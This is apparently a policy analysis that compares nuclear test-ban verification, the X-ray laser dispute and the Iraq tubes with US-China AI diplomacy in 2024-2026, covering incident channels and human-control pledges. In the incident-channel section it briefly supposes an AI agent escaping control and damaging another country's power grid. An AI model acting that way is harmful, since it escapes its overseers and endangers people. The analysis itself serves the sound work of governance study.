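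The June order is still hard to excuse on grounds of ignorance. Officials most needed to know whether other models could do what Amazon had got Fable to do. Anthropic told them on the day that other models could, and they did not believe it, which is understandable when a company is defending its own product. Lutnick could have asked CAISI, which is part of his own department, to run the comparison instead of relying on either company's word, but nothing public shows that he did so before he signed the letter.

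Other governments saw the US government treat a model as a national security threat and then let it back on the market within three weeks, without publishing its evidence for either decision. They could not tell how much the danger, the safeguards or the politics had changed. An American negotiator who later tells them that an AI system is too dangerous to release can expect them to remember this.

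## Arms-control history: technical claims that reached leaders through others

Most of the documents behind the decisions of 2025 and 2026 are still secret. Older arms-control cases are easier to judge, because governments have released many of the letters, memos and transcripts, and later evidence has settled some of the technical arguments.

### Geneva, 1958: a network designed from one explosion

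In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were considering a ban on nuclear tests, but nobody knew whether a country could cheat by testing underground. President Eisenhower suggested to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that scientists study the problem first. He called such studies "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". As Richards and Zavales (1996) explain in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the two governments misunderstood each other before the scientists met. The Soviets thought Eisenhower meant that a treaty would follow, while the Americans meant to find out whether one was feasible.

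Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva that July for what became known as the Conference of Experts. They soon agreed on how to detect tests in the air and the oceans. Deep underground tests were harder, because from a distance the only sign of one is shaking ground, which earthquakes also cause. The scientists hoped to tell the two apart by the "first motion". An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, whereas in an earthquake it should first move down at some of them.

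The Western scientists wanted five stations to record a clear first motion, and this largely determined how many stations the world would need. The Americans calculated that identifying 90% of events as small as one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) would take about 650 stations. The Soviets offered 100 to 110. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's insider account for the CIA, reports that the Western side then suggested aiming for five kilotons instead, which would take 160 to 170 control posts on land, with about 30 specialists at each, and about ten ships. The Soviets agreed. Each year, 20 to 100 earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more would still look suspicious enough to need an inspection.

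The experts had data from only one contained underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. In their report they still called the system "workable and effective", within stated limits. The next day, Eisenhower proposed treaty talks.

The message changed when the experts moved the threshold from one kiloton to five. No measurement showed that five was the right figure. It was a compromise on the political question of how much cheating a treaty could tolerate, but it reached Eisenhower as part of a scientific report. According to Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had said beforehand that he did not expect the scientists to need political guidance. A leader with no technical training could have asked why the threshold was five kilotons and how many underground explosions the estimate was based on.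 Time published the answer to the second question in *Soul-Searching Question*.

### The correction was wrong too

New American tests that October seemed to show the experts had been far too optimistic. In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the system would work reliably only down to about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an air force seismologist, then gave Congress a much higher estimate of the number of suspicious earthquakes.

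| Estimate | Earthquakes a year that could pass for a five-kiloton test |
|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, August 1958 | 20 to 100 on the world's continents |
| Romney, early 1959 | 700 to 3,000 worldwide, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China |
| American and British scientists, September 1959, assuming better equipment | 30 of five kilotons or more in the Soviet Union |
| What seismologists knew by the early 1970s | About zero in the Soviet Union and China |

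The third line comes from the State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group*, and the others from Richards and Zavales. Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated what a network could detect. Seismologists also found a better way to tell explosions from earthquakes, which produce much stronger waves along the Earth's surface, but the discovery came too late for the talks. First motion, the method the experts had relied on in 1958, proved very unreliable, but the network they recommended would have worked better than they promised.

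No politician could have found Romney's mistakes, but anyone who saw the estimate rise about thirtyfold within months had good reason to distrust both figures and to ask for more tests before giving up on a full ban.

A second problem came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. The physicist Edward Teller, who opposed a test ban, suggested an idea to scientists there, and they calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. An explosion 20 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb might then escape detection.

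Hans Bethe, a physicist who strongly supported a ban, helped present this theory to the Soviets. He was easier to believe because he was speaking against his known leaning, as any adviser would be, and he was right about the physics. It was less certain whether anyone could dig such a hole secretly, and the joint American and British group warned that even several years of work might not settle the question. An American project later planned a cavity for an explosion of just 0.1 kilotons, at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not started building the cavity.

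Officials who could not check the theory could still ask what the hole would cost and where the rock would go. Questions like these exposed at least one bad estimate. In May 1960, a study for the Pentagon estimated that 21 control posts in the Soviet Union would cost $1 billion to $5 billion, or roughly $50 million to $240 million each, which horrified the secretary of state. The plan turned out to include large airfields and hired icebreakers, and the government dropped the estimate within weeks.

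### The same data, read two ways

In late 1959 American and Soviet scientists met again to review the new data. Barth's study of the transcripts shows that they split by nationality on nearly everything. No Soviet scientist defended the American seismograph, and no American criticised it. The Soviets left out readings from two Californian stations and from a range of distances where signals are weak, while the Americans kept them.

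These choices gave different formulas for the seismic magnitude M of an explosion of Y kilotons. The American formula was M = 3.65 + log Y, and the Soviet one was M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. For a one-kiloton test the logarithm is zero, so the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. Because small earthquakes are far more common than larger ones, monitors would have to pick out such a test from among 25,000 earthquakes a year under the American formula and 3,000 under the Soviet one.

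Barth found no evidence that the Soviets doubted their own arguments, or that Washington had told its scientists to disagree. A leader on either side would have heard sincere and unanimous advice. The only sign of trouble was that every expert agreed with their own government, which a leader would have noticed only by looking at both delegations.

To get around the problem, negotiators in 1960 discussed a ban on underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which the Americans took to mean about 20 kilotons. It later turned out to mean about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site, because the rock at the two sites differs. Neither side knew that the Americans were proposing a much stricter limit for the Soviet Union than for themselves.

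By early 1963 the Soviets would accept three inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty the three governments signed that summer did not ban underground tests, and the world's nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades.

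Richards and Zavales think the low opinion of seismology did much to prevent a full ban, though it was probably not the only obstacle. The Soviets feared that inspectors would spy, and President Kennedy seems to have lacked the Senate votes for a full ban even if the two sides had agreed on how many inspections to allow. But doubts about detection gave the ban's opponents a respectable argument, much of which rested on wrong figures.

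### The X-ray laser and the unsent letters

In the 1980s, Teller was also at the centre of a dispute over the X-ray laser, a proposed weapon powered by a nuclear bomb. The device was supposed to fire beams of X-rays at enemy missiles in the instant before the explosion destroyed it. The Livermore laboratory in California, which Teller had helped to found, was developing it as part of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles.

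In December 1983, Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later he wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, about a much brighter version called Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that a single device "the size of an executive desk" could potentially destroy the whole Soviet land-based missile force. Nobody had tested Super-Excalibur in a nuclear explosion, and it existed mainly as a set of calculations.

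Roy Woodruff, who was responsible for the laser at Livermore, drafted letters of correction to both Keyworth and Nitze. He described the prospect of Livermore ever building something close to the desk-sized weapon as "not impossible, but very unlikely." The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that Woodruff not send either letter, and Woodruff sent neither. The GAO, Congress's auditor, reconstructed these events in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988).

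Batzel thought Keyworth, a physicist, would know Teller as a "technical optimist" and make allowances. Listeners can do that only if they know roughly how much to discount the claims, and Nitze and McFarlane were not physicists. Batzel objected to the second letter because it discussed money and was addressed to someone outside the normal budget process, and he suggested that Woodruff see Nitze in person. Woodruff spent about two hours with Nitze in February 1985 but left nothing in writing. He never discussed the laser with McFarlane.

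The message therefore changed when it passed through the director. Teller's claims went into government files, while the correction survived only in Nitze's memory. A reader without technical training could still have spotted a problem in the letters from phrases such as "in principle" and "considerable luck", and asked whether anyone had tested the device. At a congressional hearing in 1986, someone asked Batzel whether there were figures to support the desk-sized weapon, and he replied that there were "no data at this stage of the game". He later added that there were no data against it either.

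No lay reader could have judged some parts of the dispute. Woodruff wanted to replace "quantitative agreement" with "qualitative agreement", and the auditors found no accepted numerical line between the two terms.

### What the audit did and did not clear up

The audit surprised those who expected it to vindicate Woodruff, because it found that Livermore's official reports, including some of his own, had made claims similar to most of those he objected to. Two weeks after drafting his first correction, Woodruff sent Keyworth and others a memo saying that two of the three measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. The scientists the auditors interviewed disagreed about whether Teller's statements were accurate.

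But GAO compared Teller's claims with the laboratory's official statements and did not judge whether either was correct. A match shows only that others at Livermore shared his optimism. The official forecasts for the original laser also assumed funding that the program never received. In his unsent letter to Nitze, Woodruff estimated that the laser would not reach its intended brightness that century without about $150 million more a year. The auditors did not look for similar official statements about the most dramatic claim, the desk-sized weapon.

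An earlier audit, GAO (1986), had already established that Livermore had produced an X-ray laser but did not yet know how powerful one could become. The claim that "the X-ray laser works" was therefore true of the physics but not of the weapon, which nobody ever built.

Congressman Pete Stark demanded that GAO retract its 1988 audit as "inaccurate, misleading, and biased", and GAO refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989). Several officials who had received the claims told an Energy Department investigation that they did not feel misled, but this is weak evidence because people who have been misled often don't know it.

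### Did the laser matter at Reykjavik?

In October 1986 Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Reykjavik. They came close to agreeing to eliminate all their ballistic missiles, and even discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. The talks failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to the laboratory for ten years and Reagan refused.

Historians disagree about how much Teller had to do with this. On one view, he and his colleagues spent years persuading the White House that a shield was within reach, and Reagan gave up a historic agreement to protect a shield that did not exist. Teller met Reagan in 1982, the year before the president announced SDI, and Teller's letters went to some of the government's most senior officials.

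The other view is that SDI was Reagan's own idea. He had long disliked a peace that depended on threats of nuclear retaliation, and he announced SDI in March 1983, months before the first disputed letter. He also wanted a non-nuclear shield, but the X-ray laser needed a nuclear bomb.

The second view seems stronger on the letters. GAO traced them to Keyworth, Nitze and McFarlane but not to Reagan. Keyworth and McFarlane had left office by the time of the Reykjavik summit. Nitze attended, but by then he had heard Woodruff's objections in detail. Teller may still have helped create a general belief in Washington that science would soon make a shield possible, though that influence would be much harder to trace than the letters.

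Exaggerated claims about a government's own weapon can also distort its view of a rival. GAO noted that if the Soviets could build an X-ray laser, the United States would have to design its defences to survive one. An official who believed Teller's claims about the American laser therefore had reason to fear a Soviet one.

### The aluminium tubes

In early 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. Specialists at the Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear laboratories, thought they were for ordinary rockets.

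Two of the specialists' arguments required no knowledge of physics. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence Iraq's Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented* reports one, that a centrifuge programme would also need hundreds of thousands of other special parts, which Iraq showed no sign of trying to buy. The other answered a claim by the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency that Iraq had agreed to pay a premium for the tubes, which suggested that they were for something important. The Energy Department had asked an American manufacturer for a quote, and it was higher than the price Iraq had negotiated, according to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*. Brookings adds that the department's analysts were right and that the other agencies had effectively shut them out.

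The State Department's intelligence branch sided with the Energy Department mostly by deferring to it, so its support added little evidence about the tubes. International centrifuge experts advising the UN's nuclear agency provided better support because they reached the same conclusion independently.

ISIS (2003), the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, followed how the administration presented the dispute in public. The dissent disappeared from its public account and came back more than once.

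| Stage | What happened to the specialists' dissent |
|---|---|
| Officials' first public statements, early September 2002 | Left out, as if nobody disagreed |
| The classified National Intelligence Estimate, October 2002 | Included, as a minority view |
| President George W. Bush's State of the Union address, January 2003 | Left out |
| Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN, February 2003 | Mentioned, alongside the Iraqi government's denials |

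Officials first made the claim in public before the estimate formally set out the agencies' disagreement. ISIS reports that after it revealed the dissent, the administration acknowledged it but tried to discredit the dissenters' analysis. The estimate also recorded that the Energy Department agreed with the majority on the broader point that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, so a hurried reader could easily have thought the department supported the disputed claim too.

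Powell told the Security Council that most American experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges. That count did not show that the minority included the government's own centrifuge specialists. Anyone listening could have asked which experts disagreed. Powell knew about the dispute, and the UN's nuclear agency had briefed him on its objections.

In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the information available before the war had pointed to rockets, and that the intelligence did not support the broader claim about Iraq's nuclear programme (OnTheIssues, *Senate Intelligence Committee unanimous report on Iraq*, 2004). This is the clearest of the three failures because the specialists were right, their main reasons were easy to follow, and the officials who made the public case had access to them.

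### Why failures fill the archives

These cases show how technical claims can be distorted on their way to leaders, but not how often this happens. The Senate investigated the tubes because the United States had gone to war over weapons it did not find. The X-ray laser dispute became public only when a group opposed to SDI released details and a congressman asked for an audit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. If scientists had heeded the secretary's warning against public disagreement, later disputes would have left even less of a record.

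Suppose officials receive 1,000 technical claims, and 50 of them are badly distorted. If someone investigates half of the distorted claims but only 1% of the sound ones, the files will cover 25 distorted claims and about ten sound ones. A historian reading those files would find distortion in over 70% of cases, even though only 5% of all the claims were badly distorted.

### Scientists who started before the diplomats

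One success is well documented. In 1973, after another brief meeting of seismologists in Geneva, two young Swedish researchers concluded that such meetings would achieve little without a permanent group and a clear mandate. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes how the Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976, with members from both sides of the Cold War, to specify a worldwide system for detecting underground tests. The group was asked to work out the stations, communications and data centres, but not how much cheating a treaty could tolerate.

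The group ran three large trials, mostly using natural earthquakes, so countries could practise together without revealing anything about their weapons.

- In 1984 stations measured the timing and strength of signals and sent the figures through the world's weather-reporting network.
- In 1991 they also exchanged full recordings, and centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area analysed the data.
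- From 1995 to 2000 a prototype international centre in Virginia collected data from stations around the world, with more than 50 countries taking part.

Negotiations on a full test ban began in 1994 under a mandate, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, to take the group's work into account. The treaty's network has 170 seismic stations, the same number as in the Geneva plan of 1958 to 1960. Its 50 main stations alone can detect smaller explosions than planners in 1960 expected the full Geneva network to detect.

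The important change was in how data were handled before they reached the national delegations. In 1959 each side chose its own data points and defended the result. In the trials, scientists from rival countries first agreed on formats and procedures, then worked from shared recordings. A minister could not have checked the analysis, but could have asked whether Moscow's centre and Washington's had found the same earthquakes.

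The timing probably helped as well. Eisenhower had refused to hold political talks until the scientists agreed, so any technical doubt could hold up a treaty. The later group worked for 18 years while no treaty depended on its results. Brazil and Norway have proposed a similar group on nuclear disarmament, and VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* reports that the two countries do not want its work to become a prerequisite for disarmament.

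The group should not get all the credit, because by the 1990s the Cold War was over and seismologists had learned a great deal from the hundreds of tests that the 1963 treaty allowed. The best-known accounts, Console's and a history published by NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic research institute, were written by members of the group, who had reason to be proud of it. Good measurements did not settle the political dispute either. The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, and it has never entered into force.

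### How far the comparison with AI goes

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic about applying this history to AI. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could in principle check. Baker thinks that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. The preparation would include developing ways to check chips without exposing secrets and setting up a partial inspection system that governments could expand quickly once they had the political will.

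Daley is more doubtful. A large data centre is fairly easy to see, but the same chips may serve a company's products, scientific research and the armed forces, so an inspector checking one use may learn about the others. Better training methods can also produce a more capable model with the same computing, which would make a limit on computing outdated. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that neither could win, but a government that expects a lasting lead from AI has less reason to accept limits.

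Daley still recommends joint technical tests before governments settle their positions, and cites the Group of Scientific Experts as evidence that this can work. But the group took two decades and could rely on an existing arms-control system. Daley thinks an AI version would need much shorter rounds of testing, which national or unofficial groups could begin without waiting for a treaty.

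## US-China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China began official talks on AI without anything like the seismologists' group that prepared the way for the test-ban treaty. At a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would discuss AI's risks. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the only such meeting of Biden's presidency.

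### Geneva, May 2024

The Americans called the Geneva talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The two governments later agreed to hold a second round (Geopolitechs, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*), but it had not taken place when Biden left office. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, judged that the talks had produced no meaningful progress.

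One possible reason is that the delegations were poorly matched. Singer reports that the United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign-policy officials, who would have had trouble responding to technical points.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* says that technical expertise was "sorely lacking" on both sides. A National Security Council official and a State Department envoy led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. The briefing seems to contradict Singer, but both could be partly right, because experts can attend a meeting without leading it, and someone can know a lot about AI without having tested a leading model. At the time, America's AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, was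 only a few months old.

The other possible reason is that the two sides wanted different things. According to Singer, the Chinese officials hoped the United States would lift its export controls on chips, but it would not do so in exchange for promises about safety. China's public account supports this, since it recorded a protest against American restrictions on Chinese AI.

The two governments' different aims explain the talks better than a lack of expertise does, because those aims also explain whom each side sent. A government that wants to complain about chips doesn't need to send engineers. China had experts who could have discussed extreme risks, including Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who had already signed statements on AI's dangers with Western scientists. A better-informed Chinese delegation with the same instructions would probably still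 have asked about chips.

Ryan Hass, who helped run Xi's previous state visit to Washington while working at the White House, offers a third explanation in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He calls the meeting "shambolic" and says poor diplomatic preparation left each side expecting a different agenda. Better preparation would have exposed the disagreement over chips earlier but not removed it.

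Each of the three accounts attributes Geneva's failure to the lack of what it recommends. Singer recommends talks on how to test models, the Asia Society briefing recommends stronger institutions, and Hass recommends more groundwork by diplomats.

### A promise about nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 the Asia Society briefing still called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

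The promise required no judgement about what AI could do, such as how often a model misreads radar data or whose models were better. It also required no change in American policy, because the 2022 US nuclear policy review already required human involvement. Even so, the two governments took just over a year after the San Francisco summit to agree to it, so a shortage of technical knowledge cannot be the only thing holding these talks back.

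The promise is also narrow. Suppose a president receives an AI system's assessment, based on satellite and radar data, that missiles are almost certainly on their way and will land in twelve minutes. The president still makes the decision, so the promise is kept, but nobody has time to check the assessment behind it. The American policy of 2022 goes further and requires a human in every action critical to informing the decision or carrying it out. Extending the Lima promise in the same way would be much harder, because negotiators would have to agree on what AI may do inside a warning system.

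### What unofficial talks pass on

Talks also take place in Track II dialogues, where experts and former officials from different countries meet unofficially and often report back to their governments. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have run one on AI and national security for seven years.

R. David Edelman, an American participant who used to work in the White House, says on the Brookings podcast that officials rely on outsiders to explore ideas because they have no time for "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies of every element". He adds that governments can adopt or reject the results while keeping "total deniability".

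Because the dialogues are deniable, outsiders can't easily tell which ideas reach officials. If an idea from a dialogue appears in an official statement, officials may have taken it from the dialogue or thought of it themselves. If both delegations picked it up at the same unofficial meeting, their agreement on it counts for less than it seems to. Ideas probably reach officials more directly in China. According to the Asia Society briefing, the foreign ministry there depends heavily on outside experts, including a Tsinghua institute whose honorary dean is a former vice foreign minister. The briefing also reports that American officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers.

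The two sides may also judge a dialogue's success differently. Tsinghua CISS, the university centre that works with Brookings, suggests that keeping a channel open may reduce risk in itself. Edelman says, "No one wants to have a conversation for its own sake." A Chinese participant could therefore report a friendly meeting with no results as a success, while an American participant reported it as a failure. Hass adds that several meetings can pass without progress before one achieves a lot, which is a reason not to judge official talks by Geneva alone.

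Some of the joint work by Brookings and Tsinghua has been on shared definitions of AI terms. Without them, two officials can agree on a sentence about "autonomous" weapons and still disagree about which weapons it covers. In 2026, the two governments' accounts of their talks used different names for AI.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Xi in Beijing in mid-May. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. A White House fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), presented the visit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. The Asia Society briefing noted some weeks later that Washington had still issued no statement on the AI dialogue. It took this as a sign that the Americans were less ready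 for one, though the White House may have thought that voters cared more about farm exports.

*China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the whole visit and finds a "mutually useful ambiguity". Both claimed to have agreed on "strategic stability", but each meant something different by it.

The two sides also gave different reasons for talking about AI. Singer's reason was that American models had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would soon do the same. Asia Times (2026) reported in the summer that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared it was losing the AI race. A Chinese official who believed this could dismiss an American warning about a dangerous model as an attempt to slow China down, without looking at any test results.

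### Why the treasury secretary leads

The next official talks took place in September. They were the first in Trump's second term to deal only with AI, and Treasury Secretary Bessent was to lead them (Chen, 2026, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). Bessent got the job because the AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations that Trump had already asked him to run. According to the Asia Society briefing, the Treasury does not usually have a major role in AI policy, and his staff is small.

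CAISI knows more about testing leading models than any other part of the American government, but it can only make recommendations. In April the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order. The Asia Society briefing uses the term "expertise-authority gap" for the general problem that the people who can test models are not the people who can make decisions about them.

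China's foreign ministry has neither the technical staff to assess a model nor the rank to direct the relevant ministries and security services. China's closest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes that does no testing itself, although several of its members do. It is therefore unclear who an American tester's Chinese counterpart would be.

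Suppose CAISI finds that a model can do something dangerous. The finding might pass through Treasury staff, Bessent, a Chinese negotiator and the foreign ministry before it reaches a researcher in Beijing who can assess it. At the error rates in the earlier example, these four intermediaries would cut the likelihood ratio from 9 to about 2. A direct call from CAISI to the researcher would avoid this loss, but the researcher would still have to decide whether to trust an American agency.

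Chinese researchers argue that they need access to a model to assess its safety. In Washington, this can sound like a demand for American technology. The researchers have a point, since AISI also relies on access to models, but "access" could mean a paid account, a version with its safeguards off, or a copy of the model itself. A paid account would give away very little, while a copy would give away almost everything. An American official who did not know the difference would have to judge the request by who was making it, and would probably refuse all three.

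Company heads offer a more direct source of technical knowledge. Roll Call's *Donald Trump Speaks with Reporters After AI Luncheon* (2026) is a transcript of Trump speaking to the press on 29 September, a few days after Xi left Washington, alongside Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and Dario Amodei, among others. It shows that these people have direct access to the president, but it doesn't record what they told him over lunch.

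### Washington, September 2026: agreement on everything but the name

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that on the second day Trump said he wanted to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards that same day to keep AI under human control. Trump may have meant only that neither side planned to announce new rules at the summit. But anyone who relied on Trump's account of China's position would not have learned that Xi was asking for safeguards.

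The governments then published lists of what they had agreed. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the American list, and *中美达成八点成果共识* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese one.

| Subject | White House | Xinhua, China's state news agency |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence", or "SI" | "Artificial intelligence" throughout |
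| Topic of the dialogue | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI incidents |

Apart from the name, the two lists match closely, which suggests that officials had worked on the text together. According to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson who was asked about the name said that China "respects" the American choice, but this does not commit China to using it.

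Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, while researchers use it only for AI that is far better than people at nearly everything. Under the researchers' definition, a channel for "SI incidents" might never carry a message about today's systems. The difference probably won't cause trouble while everyone knows what Trump means, but people may later read a written agreement without knowing what he meant.

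The term could also mislead people in the other direction, because American officials who use it could make a capability claim by accident. A Chinese analyst who reads that the American armed forces will limit what "SI" may do might wonder whether those forces already have a superintelligent system.

### An incident channel with no threshold

Bessent had worked on the incident channel in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. Some people have compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and that analysts valued it as a way to stop disputes from escalating, although the summit produced no major breakthrough. The channel could be very useful if, for example, an AI agent made by an American company got out of control and damaged a Chinese power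 grid. A quick explanation might persuade Beijing that it was not under attack.

But as Berkowitz points out, it is unclear which incidents are serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. An example with invented numbers shows why the reporting threshold matters. Suppose a country's AI systems cause 100 strange events a year, two of them dangerous. A loose rule that flags 90% of the dangerous events and 10% of the harmless ones would produce about 12 alerts, about two of them real. A strict rule that flags half of the dangerous events and 1% of the harmless ones would produce about two alerts, one of them real, and miss the other dangerous event.

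Experts can estimate these numbers, but choosing between the rules means deciding how many false alarms a president will accept. The scientists at Geneva in 1958 made a similar political choice when they settled on five kilotons.

The countries could also choose different rules without knowing it. If American officials thought China used the loose rule when it actually used the strict one, they would be too reassured when China reported nothing. They would believe that a dangerous Chinese incident had a 10% chance of going unreported, when the real chance was 50%.

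Secrecy makes it harder to agree on a common threshold. Under Trump's executive order of June 2026, security agencies are to use a classified benchmark to decide which models have advanced enough cyber abilities to need special attention, according to the Asia Society briefing. Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, since it could reveal what American hackers can do. But an American negotiator may not be free to tell the Chinese what Washington considers dangerous.

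Even a clear message may be hard to believe. If a government's AI agent escaped and caused damage, the government would call it an accident, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. Only technical records could show which had happened, and sharing them would reveal secrets about the system.

The encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December would be a difficult case for any threshold. The discovery involved no accident or attack, so it may not count as an "incident". Yet if the affected algorithms also protect Chinese networks, Beijing would want to know about the weaknesses more than about most accidents.

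In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum, drawing on the two countries' military talks on safety at sea. They find that such forums can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The maritime talks are an encouraging model in some ways, but China suspended them in 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. Incidents at sea are also much easier to deal with than incidents involving software, because when two ships nearly collide, both crews know that it happened and roughly where.

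People also disagree about which topic to start with. On the Brookings podcast, Hass thinks cyberattacks on critical infrastructure are the most pressing concern for both sides. The Asia Society briefing describes cyber as especially delicate, because Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure and copying American models. It suggests nuclear, biological and related weapons may be easier, since neither government wants terrorists to get help from a chatbot. That seems right for a first exchange between testers, but the new channel is most likely to be needed for cyber incidents.

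### Shenzhen, November 2026: one understanding in three versions

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it "good to have at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that "we didn't get into the definition".

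These may not be Trump's exact words. BigGo Finance converts dollar amounts into yen, so its English article may be a translation from Japanese, in which case the quotations were translated twice. The article's summary suggests that he meant the definition of superintelligence, but the main text says that he meant the definition of "minimum". Either way, the leaders had agreed to have guardrails without saying what they would be. The same day, Trump said that he would not allow strong regulation of SI.

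The next day Bessent gave CNBC more detail about one of the guardrails. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him describing it in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

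They sound alike, but they forbid different things. The cases in this table are invented.

| Case | "Any military decisions" | Not "autonomous for major military actions" | No "major military operation" launched without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's AI shoots down an incoming missile by itself | Forbidden | Allowed, unless this is "major" | Allowed, unless this is "major" |
| A general starts an offensive, and for a week AI picks and strikes targets alone | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
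| An AI agent cuts off a city's power without approval, as part of a military campaign that a general ordered | Forbidden | Forbidden if this is "major" | Allowed, unless this is a new "operation" |
| An officer approves 200 targets chosen by AI in ten minutes | Allowed if approval counts as involvement | Probably allowed | Allowed |

The first version would force real changes. Warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a person might be too slow. If their software counts as SI, the first version would require someone to be involved every time the guns fire. The third version would change almost nothing, because people already decide when to start wars. The second lies in between, and its effect depends on who decides what is "major".

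The last case in the table shows how little "involved" can mean, since the officer has three seconds for each target, which is not enough time to check anything. All three versions probably allow this, though it is close to what people fear when they imagine machines choosing whom to kill.

China's text, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together against AI's risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is broader than anything Bessent said, because it covers all AI, and "control" is a stronger word than "involved". But it is also weaker, because Xi called for it rather than both leaders agreeing to it. The report does not mention military AI.

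Bessent may have been right even though Xinhua's report does not mention the point. Official summaries are short, and the leaders may have agreed on it in conversation. But the same report records one agreement, to draw up a plan for the relationship as a whole, so its writers were willing to name things both sides had accepted. An American official who told an ally that China had promised to keep humans in military decisions would be relying on Bessent's word.

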